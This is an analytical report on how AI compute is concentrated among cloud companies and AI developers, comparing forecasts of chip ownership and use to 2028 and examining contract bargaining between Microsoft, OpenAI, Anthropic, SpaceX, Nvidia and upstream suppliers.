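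Spending forecasts suggest continued concentration. By November the bank expected large cloud companies and specialised data-centre operators to invest $1.66 trillion in 2027, with two companies paying more than 40% of it, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026). In August, Moody's had expected six companies to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027 (Fortune (2026)). The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, so only part of the gap can be due to rising forecasts.

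### Testing AI 2027 against the end of 2025

AI 2027 was published in April 2025, so its projections for the end of that year can already be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates. Dean estimated the chips each company had at the end of 2024, then added those he expected it to buy in 2025. To estimate the purchases, he took announced capital expenditure, estimated how much would go on AI servers, and divided that amount by a price per H100e. The table adds up his figures for each company.

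| Holder | AI 2027's projection (million H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (million H100e) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 18 | 20 | −10% |
| Google, as owner | 4.0 | 5.0 | −20% |
| Meta, as owner | 2.7 | 2.3 | +17% |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.62 | +140% |
| OpenAI, as user | 1.6 | 1.74 | −7% |

Dean came close on both the world total and OpenAI's compute, which he expected to average 9% of that total over the months around the end of 2025. His largest error was for xAI. He accepted the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, which would have bought 1.3 million H100e at the price he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had less than half that amount in total at the end of the year.

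The error for Google may come from the assumed price of its chips. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google paid $22,000 per H100e, while the other companies paid about $37,000, because it used its own TPUs. For 2025 he expected the others' price to fall to about $22,500 but Google's only to $20,000, which removed most of its advantage. If Google had still paid about 60% of what the others did, the same $44 billion would have bought 3.3 million H100e instead of 2.2 million, bringing its total to 5.1 million, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. Other errors may have contributed, but a forecast based on spending has to allow for companies that make their own chips.

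This test covers only nine months and relies on Epoch AI's estimates, but it gives reasons to doubt two of Dean's shares for December 2027. To own 9% of his projected 100 million H100e, xAI would need 9 million, which means growing 3.8-fold a year from the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1,531 MW in February 2027, enough for about 1.8 million H100e at the GB200's efficiency. Dean also expected Google's share to fall from 21% to 18%, because it already had so much compute that it would expand more slowly. But Google had about 25% at the end of 2025. To fall to 18% in two years, its annual growth factor would have to be 15% lower than the world's, while Morgan Stanley expects it to add more capacity than any of the other four companies.

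### Concentration in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's owner shares are detailed enough to give a range for the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Three companies have 18% each, two have 9%, and an AI developer that builds its own data centres has 6%:

3 × 18² + 2 × 9² + 6² = 1,170

Smaller US companies would own another 9%, China's four largest technology companies 8%, and the rest of the world 5%. Treating each of these groups as a single firm would add 170 points, so the index would be between 1,170 and 1,340. That is well below the 1,800 threshold and similar to the range for 2025, 1,150 to 1,600. The five largest owners would have 72%, compared with 71% for the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Even in a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean did not expect ownership to become much more concentrated.

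His forecast for users gives a similar index of at least 1,100, counting China's AI development as a single national effort with 12%. Microsoft and Amazon own 36% of the chips but are not among the leading users, while OpenAI and Anthropic use 31%. The index for owners counts Microsoft separately from its largest tenant. If OpenAI is the developer with 6% and a contract gave Microsoft control of those chips too, the two would count as one owner with 24%, and the index would rise by 216 points.

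The choice of market matters more. Dean's five US developers together use 65% of the world's compute. If they were the whole market, OpenAI's share would be 31% instead of 20%, and the index would be about 2,270, which is highly concentrated. This higher index describes the companies capable of training the most advanced models, while the lower one covers the whole market for AI chips, including chips used to recommend videos or run small companies' models.

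### AI 2027's forecast for users

Dean expected the five developers' combined share to rise to 65% by December 2027, up from 38% of running chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Part of that increase would come from OpenAI and Anthropic renting more. Dean assumed, as an illustration, that OpenAI would be the leading developer. Its share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%, and Anthropic's from 4% to 11%.

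Much of the rest comes from Google and Meta using their own chips differently. Dean estimated that each devoted about 30% of its chips to developing advanced AI in 2024, and he expected this to reach 90% at Google and 80% at Meta. This is why his forecast has Google's AI laboratory rising from 6% to 16% of the world's compute even as the share Google owns falls. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind used 46% of Google's running chips at the end of 2025. If that proportion stayed the same and Google owned 18% of the world's compute, DeepMind would have about 8%, half of Dean's forecast. For DeepMind to reach 16%, Google would have to take chips from cloud customers and its own search and advertising.

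Dean assumed that xAI would use everything it owned, but he mistakenly gave it 9% as an owner and 12% as a user. Using 9% for both would lower the five developers' total to 62%. That assumption has also proved wrong, because xAI's successor agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

### Patel's case for two dominant users

Patel bases his forecast on contracts that the developers have signed. He estimates that OpenAI had 2 GW at the beginning of 2026 and Anthropic slightly less, and that each will have more than 5 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic's total includes the chips Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to its own customers. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. He expects the two companies together to take about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027, reaching half by the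 end of that year.

Dylan Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), pointed out that each developer's capacity was tripling every year. If that trend continued from 2 GW, each would have 6 GW at the end of 2026, 18 GW at the end of 2027 and 54 GW at the end of 2028, or more than 100 GW between them. Dylan Patel thought 100 GW "may be a little difficult", because the two developers would have to take 70 to 80% of the new compute in 2028.

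His figures show how much the two developers would need for a majority. He agrees that the world would have more than 200 GW by the end of 2028. Subtracting three years of additions leaves about 50 GW at the start of 2026, of which the two developers had about 4 GW. If they took 30% of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they would have 35.5 GW, or about 18 GW each. The result for 2028 depends on their share of that year's additions and how much better the new chips are.

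Patel estimates this improvement at 3 to 5 times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Older capacity therefore delivers less performance per watt, and since the developers have mostly new chips, their share of the world's performance is higher than their share of its power. The table applies the same improvement to all capacity added from 2026 onwards, whoever uses it.

| The two developers' share of 2028 additions | Share of world power, end of 2028 | Share of performance, chips 3 times better | Share of performance, chips 5 times better |
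|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 41% | 42% |
| 60% | 39% | 45% | 46% |
| 75% | 44% | 51% | 53% |

Better chips add 6 to 9 percentage points to the two developers' combined share, mostly from the first threefold improvement, but cannot give them a majority by themselves. As long as the two developers take no more than half of each year's additions, and everyone else gets equally good chips, they will have less than half of the total. With chips four times better, they would need about 70% of the 2028 additions to reach 50%, or about 65% if the world had only 21 GW of IT power at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

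The improvement may also be smaller. By rated speed, Nvidia's GB200 does only about 1.75 times as much computation per watt as the H100. Patel's higher figure presumably reflects newer chips and their performance on real AI workloads. Using 1.75 in the first row of the table would give the two developers 38 or 39%.

Patel's forecast of a majority by late 2028 therefore requires the developers to take a much larger share of new capacity in 2028 than in 2027. He says this would be impossible at current prices, because many companies can earn more from a chip than it costs to rent and would bid against OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much. Reaching 100 GW looks harder still. Starting from 35.5 GW, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 92% of the 70 GW of new capacity he expects in 2028, or 81% of the 80 GW he treats as an upper bound.

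The forecasts for the end of 2027 are much closer together. AI 2027 gives OpenAI and Anthropic 31% of the world's compute, Patel's figures imply 34 to 36% measured by performance, and Epoch AI's illustration gives 36%. Their agreement is useful because the methods differ. Dean worked from spending and expected revenue in April 2025, Patel from contracts signed by August 2026, and Epoch AI from past growth. But all three assume that demand for these developers' models keeps growing quickly. If it does, a combined share of about a third at the end of 2027 is plausible, and a share of 40 to 50% a year later is more likely than a clear majority.

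### Developers' targets and contracts

OpenAI's own forecast is lower than Patel's figures imply. The company internally forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI, which uses 12 GW as an example. Growing from 1.9 GW to 12 GW would mean 2.5-fold growth a year, slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years. It would also leave OpenAI a third below the 18 GW implied by Patel's share of additions. If Anthropic also had 12 GW, the two companies would have about 23% of world performance at the end of 2027 instead of about 35%. However, OpenAI may have raised its target since Epoch AI reported it in May 2026, and Patel claims to know of contracts that are not public.

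The estimates for 2026 agree more closely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Patel says a megawatt usually costs $10 to $15 million a year, so $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.3 to 5 GW. If OpenAI grew from 1.9 GW to Patel's year-end figure of slightly more than 5 GW, it would average about 3.5 GW, which is within that range.

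Anthropic has published fewer capacity totals, but in April 2026 it signed deals with Amazon and Google to expand its capacity by several gigawatts. Amazon aimed to have 1 GW of its chips running for Anthropic that year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Contracts extend much further. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 GW for OpenAI: 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 10 GW of chips designed with Broadcom and 6 GW from AMD. Its count of 6 GW for Anthropic is too low because Amazon and Google have not stated the size of all their agreements with the company in gigawatts. These contracts run for years, and most of the capacity does not exist yet. The ratio of 26 to 6 therefore reflects how the companies announce deals more than their future shares.

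Air Street Press also tracks how many of Nvidia's newest chips have reached data centres. It lists 2.07 million GB200 and GB300 processors, and counts 5% of them (about 100,000) as running by July 2026 and 80% as only announced. The count of running processors is too low, because Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus alone had about 100,000 by the end of 2025. The 5% figure is therefore not a good reason to discount the contracts.

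Established cloud companies announce how fast their own capacity will grow, but forecasting their share also requires an estimate of how fast the world's capacity will grow. Microsoft told investors that its AI capacity would grow by more than 80% in a year and that its total data-centre footprint would double in two years, according to CIO Dive. If the world's AI capacity doubled in the same year, 80% growth would reduce Microsoft's share by a tenth.

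New developers are unlikely to change the ranking by 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives median estimates of 0.21 GW for Discovery Loop, which several leading Google researchers founded in August 2026, and 0.12 GW for Reflection AI. Thinking Machines Lab has an agreement with Nvidia for at least 1 GW from early 2027, but that is a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic should each have by the end of 2026. FutureSearch sees about a 25% chance that a larger company will absorb Reflection AI's staff, which would leave Reflection AI with almost no compute of its own.

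### What could change the order

The forecasts all put Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the largest owners, but they differ on which will be first. Google leads today, measured in H100 equivalents. Amazon leads in Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2028, measured in gigawatts, and Dean expected a three-way tie. Amazon and Google are both building for Anthropic, so a change in who supplies it could decide which company is first.

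A shortage of electricity could change companies' ranking more quickly than a change in spending. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data-centre developers will be 32 GW short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need, according to The Tribune. A company forecast to add 9 GW but able to power only 6 GW would fall behind one that was forecast to add 7 GW and had secured power for all of it. The bank thinks companies with strong credit are getting power sooner, which would help the largest owners keep their positions. But local opposition could block even a rich company's site. Morgan Stanley regards local decisions as a greater obstacle than federal policy, according to Fortune.

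Patel thinks Meta and SpaceX are the most likely challengers to the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can build without first finding a tenant. Most cloud companies need a customer's commitment before they can borrow, but Meta and SpaceX can finish a data centre and then decide whether to use it or rent it out. If both kept their capacity, they would have 29.7 GW between them in 2028, by Morgan Stanley's forecast. If they rented most of it to the two developers, they would remain large owners, but OpenAI and Anthropic would move closer to a majority of use.

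OpenAI and Anthropic could also lose the revenue that allows them to outbid others. Patel argues that this happens when they hold back their best models for safety or regulatory reasons, because competitors' models then become more attractive. His main example in August was Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI announced its release on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra*, so that delay was short. A longer delay, or a general fall in demand for AI, would leave more chips with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have other uses for them.

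OpenAI and Anthropic's share of new capacity in 2027 will be the best early test of whether they can hold a majority by the end of 2028. If they take about half of 50 GW of new capacity, or roughly 25 GW, a majority will be within reach. If OpenAI ends 2027 with 12 GW and Anthropic has no more than that, they will have added about 11 to 14 GW between them. Even if they then took every new chip in 2028, they would have slightly less than half of the world's AI data-centre power, or about 55% of its performance if the new chips were three times better. If their 2027 additions are that low, a forecast for 2028 should start from a combined share of a quarter or less.

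## Bargaining between chip suppliers, data-centre owners and AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic could be using about a third of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, but other companies will own most of it. Contracts between developers, data-centre owners and chip makers determine how they divide the profits, and the terms depend largely on what each side could do without a deal.

### How alternatives set the price

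Economists call the best result a party could get without a deal its outside option. An owner won't rent out capacity for less than its next-best tenant would pay, and a developer won't pay more than the capacity is worth or more than it would cost elsewhere. Any price between these limits leaves both sides better off. A standard model, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, puts the price halfway between them if the two sides bargain equally well:

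price = (owner's minimum + developer's maximum) ÷ 2

Suppose a year's use of 1 GW is worth $20 billion to a developer, and owner A could rent it to other customers for $12 billion. If A is the only possible supplier, the developer would pay up to $20 billion. If they split the $8 billion difference equally, the price is $16 billion and the developer gains $4 billion.

Now suppose two more owners, B and C, each have 1 GW available. B would accept $13 billion and C $14.5 billion. The developer could go to B, so it will not pay A more than $13 billion. The price falls to $12.5 billion and the developer's gain rises to $7.5 billion.

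| Situation | A's minimum ($bn) | Developer's maximum ($bn) | Price ($bn) | Developer's gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has capacity | 12 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A, B and C have capacity | 12 | 13 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| A rival developer has taken B's capacity | 12 | 14.5 | 13.25 | 6.75 |
| Other tenants would pay $19bn for any of the three sites | 19 | 19 | 19 | 1 |

C affects the price only once B has sold out, when it saves the developer $2.75 billion. In a shortage, the developer benefits more from one supplier with spare capacity than from having three suppliers.

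The developer also loses its advantage if it needs all 3 GW, because it can't threaten to replace A with B when it is already renting B's capacity. If each gigawatt is worth $20 billion to it, it pays $16 billion to A, $16.5 billion to B and $17.25 billion to C. A long list of suppliers may therefore mean only that no single supplier had enough capacity.

### Hold-up, commitments and refusal to supply

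A company's outside options get worse once it has spent money that is useful only with one partner. If the developer has adapted its software to A's chips and would have to spend $2 billion to adapt it to B's, it will pay A up to $15 billion when the contract comes up for renewal. The price rises from $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, an effect economists call hold-up.

Owners face the same risk. Suppose A builds a site to suit one developer at a cost of $11 billion a year, including loan repayments, and nobody else would pay more than $8 billion a year. Once the site is finished, the developer can demand a new price. If B is still available at $13 billion, the price halfway between $8 billion and $13 billion is $10.5 billion, which is less than the site costs. A would foresee this and refuse to build without a binding contract.

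The usual solution is a long-term "take-or-pay" commitment, under which the developer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. This protects the owner and reassures its lenders. It also fixes the developer's price, but the developer can no longer credibly threaten to leave, because it would have to pay for both the old capacity and the new.

Exclusivity goes further by forbidding the developer to buy elsewhere. A right of first refusal is milder, since the developer can seek other offers but the existing supplier can match them. It still discourages rivals, because a rival that spends months planning a site wins the contract only if the existing supplier decides the terms are not worth matching.

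An owner that also sells AI models may refuse to rent to a competitor, which economists call foreclosure. If A were the only supplier, renting to the developer would earn it $4 billion more than renting to someone else. But refusing would be more profitable if A's own models would earn an extra $6 billion without this competitor. If B were also available, the developer would rent from B instead, and A would lose the rent without removing the competitor. An owner can also foreclose partially, by delivering late or keeping the best chips for itself.

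### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's rights

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in June 2019, with $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies have since renegotiated several times, relaxing the rules on where OpenAI could get compute before those on where it could sell its models.

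| Date | Where OpenAI could get new compute | Where it could sell access to its models | Main commitments to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft only | Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Revenue share |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | Programming interface exclusive to Azure | Revenue share, with the contract running to 2030 |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | Programming interface still exclusive to Azure | An additional $250 billion of Azure services |
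| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but normally Azure first | $250 billion by 2032; 20% of revenue to 2030, up to a cap |

In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). That right ended in October, when OpenAI announced an additional $250 billion commitment to Azure. By then OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to infrastructure and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) points out that this was far more than Microsoft would want to finance. Microsoft therefore gave up a right it could not have used in full and received a very large order in return.

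In November, OpenAI used its new freedom to sign a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*. A plan to sell OpenAI's products through AWS then caused a dispute, because Microsoft still had exclusive rights to distribute the models. Reuters' *OpenAI ends Microsoft exclusivity; frees path for Amazon, Google deals* cites a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft was considering legal action over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the AWS plan directly prompted the next renegotiation.

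Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement of 27 April 2026 let OpenAI sell through any cloud. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would still launch first on Azure. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that this priority does not apply if Microsoft cannot or will not provide what the product needs. Microsoft can therefore no longer delay a launch because it is short of capacity.

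OpenAI gained the advantage over Microsoft in access to compute and customers, but made financial concessions in return. Microsoft stopped giving OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, while OpenAI kept paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue. Microsoft also removed a clause that would have let OpenAI stop those payments once it achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human ability.

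OpenAI's purchases have changed more slowly than its rights to buy compute elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft in the accounts it examined. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2032, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft comes to about $36 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At that rate, Microsoft's share will shrink if OpenAI's total spending keeps growing.

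Microsoft also introduced its own frontier models in June 2026, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). These models make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's and give it a competing use for its chips.

### How Anthropic spread its demand

Anthropic has never depended on one cloud as much as OpenAI did. When Amazon agreed to invest in it in 2023, Google was already an investor and a supplier. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its contracts with Google and Amazon and added the neocloud CoreWeave as a supplier.

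Anthropic's S-1, the US filing for its stock-market listing, gives the size of these commitments. The amended version of 2 November raised the minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The dates for Google and Amazon come from *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times).

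| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Through 2033 | Anthropic pays even if it does not use the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Through 2036 | Anthropic pays even if it does not use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Not stated | Anthropic pays even if it does not use the capacity |
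| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds | Up to $86 billion | Through 2033 and 2034 | Not stated |

The figure for Nscale and Lambda comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report on an earlier draft, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic has guaranteed Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion between them, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a cloud company that builds late also has to wait for its money.

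Google's minimum is larger than Amazon's and covers a shorter period, but in April Anthropic described AWS as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Google and Amazon are competing for Anthropic's business, and each has helped to weaken the other's hold over Anthropic.

A contract with a second cloud is a useful threat only if the developer can move its work there. Anthropic has built software that assigns work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes this as the result of "years of significant investment". In the earlier example, such software would weaken A's advantage at renewal by reducing the $2 billion cost of moving to B.

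This flexibility has not ended Anthropic's shortage of compute. Its prospectus says demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore needs several suppliers and cannot easily turn one down when another makes a better offer.

The clouds have a second source of leverage over Anthropic because they also sell its models. Customers buying through the clouds provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Fees to sales partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic earned about $7.8 billion through the clouds in those six months, so the fees may have amounted to about a third of that revenue. Through these fees, the clouds can recover part of what Anthropic gains when they compete to supply it.

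Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its purchases. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. A general shortage could have caused the same difficulty. The cloud companies also signed very large contracts with Anthropic that year, which makes it less likely that they were trying to drive it out of the market.

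Some of Anthropic's suppliers own part of it, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it, so it would lose rent and part of its investment if Anthropic failed. But the stake is too small to make Amazon indifferent between Anthropic's models and its own. If a shortage forced Amazon to choose which to supply, each dollar of profit from its own models would be worth a full dollar to it, while a dollar of Anthropic's profit would be worth about nine cents, plus whatever Amazon earned in rent and fees.

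Anthropic is also leasing compute without going through a rival cloud, under a programme called Anthropic Direct in which partners find the land and power and run the sites. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. The arrangement gives Anthropic an alternative to the large clouds but adds another long commitment.

Those commitments could become a serious weakness if demand slows. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated values will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term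 investments in June, so it could cover a gap for a while, but it needs to keep growing quickly.

### Why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, had built to train its own model, Grok. In February Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports that the site had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

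Anthropic needed capacity immediately, since it was limiting even paying customers' use of its models. SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus 2 and had chips in Colossus 1 that did not suit its plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the several kinds of Nvidia chip in Colossus 1 made it inefficient for training Grok but still useful for serving Anthropic's customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that SpaceX also had trouble with communication delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres.

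SpaceX also needed the money. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Refusing to supply Anthropic would have made little sense, because SpaceX would have lost a large rent by leaving the chips idle, while Anthropic could have kept buying from several other companies.

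SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 (quoted in Willison 2026) that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. The agreement had grown to include part of Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 chips, so the full monthly fee comes to about $5.30 per chip per hour. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's 220,000 chips are equivalent to 300,000 H100s. If the remaining chips were Blackwells, the total would be equivalent to roughly 560,000 H100s, and the price would be about $3 per H100-equivalent per hour, above the $2.40 that Patel had seen developers accept. This rough calculation supports Epoch AI's suggestion that Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

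The right to cancel mattered almost as much as the price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the contract at nearly $45 billion, but either company could end it with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term so it could take the capacity back. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce. SpaceX therefore had a good alternative to Anthropic, even though it had little use of its own for Colossus 1.

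By October the terms had changed. Anthropic's prospectus describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The earliest either can exit is now April 2027, compared with early November 2026 under the June terms. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) gives the same total, monthly payment and notice period.

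Anthropic thus gained time, and SpaceX gave up some of the flexibility Musk had wanted. SpaceX also came to depend more on its tenant. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. The filings do not show whether Anthropic now pays less per chip, because the total capacity has also changed.

Anthropic's position would still be weak if SpaceX decided to end the agreement. A large data centre takes at least a year to build, so a tenant with 90 days' notice can replace the capacity only if someone else has chips available. During a shortage, SpaceX could find another tenant much more easily than Anthropic could find a data centre comparable to Colossus.

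### Nvidia's influence over which clouds grow

Nvidia can influence which cloud companies have capacity to offer. When its chips sell out, it can raise the price until demand falls, or keep the price lower and decide which customers must wait. Nvidia does not publish how it makes that choice. A cloud company that receives 100,000 H100s three months before its rivals can earn about $530 million in revenue over that period by renting them out at $2.40 an hour each, and it can also sign tenants first.

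Nvidia has a commercial reason to help neoclouds. The hyperscalers Google and Amazon design their own chips, which gives them more leverage when they negotiate with Nvidia. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave mostly have no such alternative. The more chips neoclouds can buy, the less Nvidia depends on hyperscalers, which account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

Financial support can make those purchases possible. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia would buy, through April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave could not rent to others. A lender can then rely on some income from the chips even if a tenant leaves. The guarantee also strengthens CoreWeave in negotiations, because it need not accept a very low offer to avoid leaving servers idle.

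Nvidia's investments in developers may support demand for its chips in a similar way. Its investment in Anthropic accompanied the $30 billion Azure commitment, and Microsoft runs much of its AI capacity on Nvidia chips. Nvidia also invested alongside Amazon and Microsoft when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. But neither developer is exclusive to Nvidia. Anthropic has kept expanding its use of TPUs and Trainium, and OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom.

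Designing chips in-house can also remove a layer of profit. Suppose a product costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 units minus one for each dollar of price. A single company that makes and sells it would earn the most, $1,600, by charging $60 and selling 40 units. If a monopoly chip maker instead sells to a monopoly cloud company, the chip maker charges $60, the cloud company charges $80, and customers buy only 20 units. The two companies' combined profit is then $1,200. Economists call this effect of two successive markups double marginalisation. Real clouds are not monopolies, but the example shows why Google and Amazon can benefit from making their own chips even if those chips are somewhat worse than Nvidia's.

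### Are the strongest chokepoints upstream?

The companies that supply Nvidia, Google and Amazon have fewer competitors than cloud providers do. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each stage of the supply chain, from AI models back to minerals, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

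| Stage | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 | Usage on one platform, July 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue, 2025 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market shares, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market shares, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC's 90% share |
| Leading-edge lithography | About 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML as sole supplier |

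Akimitsu concludes that the most serious chokepoints lie upstream, towards the raw materials, while public debate and regulation focus on models and clouds. He finds that mineral supply is very concentrated by country, with a concentration index of 9,804 for gallium, almost all of which comes from China. Competition authorities in the United States or Europe cannot create a second lithography company or order a foreign government to open a refinery, so export controls and industrial policy are the main tools at those stages.

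The figures for packaging and lithography are more reliable than those for models and clouds. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026, which can't be representative of the whole market because OpenAI and Anthropic sell so much directly. The cloud figure of 1,410 includes ordinary cloud computing, although it falls within the range of 1,150 to 1,600 for owners of AI chips at the end of 2025. A narrower market, such as the five developers in AI 2027's forecast, could be much more concentrated.

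Akimitsu's argument about prices also applies better to some inputs than to others. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price increase would hardly matter, but a complete loss of supply could stop production. Packaging is about 15% of spending on AI chip components and memory is about 63%, so doubling the price of packaging would raise component costs by about 15%, while doubling the price of memory would raise them by about 63%. Memory makers can therefore put heavy pressure on AI companies through price alone, even though memory has a much lower HHI than packaging.

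A high HHI does not by itself prove market power, as Akimitsu acknowledges. He cites economists who warn that a company may have a large share because it is more efficient, and that defining a market too broadly gives misleading results. He responds that each upstream stage is a separate step for which buyers have few or no substitutes.

That is a good reason to think buyers depend on TSMC and ASML, but it does not show how the two sides divide the gains. The HHI measures concentration only among sellers, and the buyers are concentrated too: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use over 90% of the world's most advanced packaging capacity. They could not replace TSMC quickly, but TSMC would have very expensive equipment idle if Nvidia stopped ordering. Each side has no good alternative to the other, so either could get the better terms.

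The cloud market, by contrast, has a low HHI, yet Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. When no supplier has spare capacity, even a small cloud company can charge more. The HHI is more useful for identifying suppliers whose loss would do the most damage than for predicting which will earn the most.

### Why the model market tends to concentrate

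The index for models may not stay low. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that the market for general-purpose models naturally tends to concentrate, because large developers use compute, data and skilled staff more efficiently. Training a model costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so a developer with more users has a lower training cost per user. Economies of scope add to large developers' advantage, since the same model can write software, answer questions and summarise documents.

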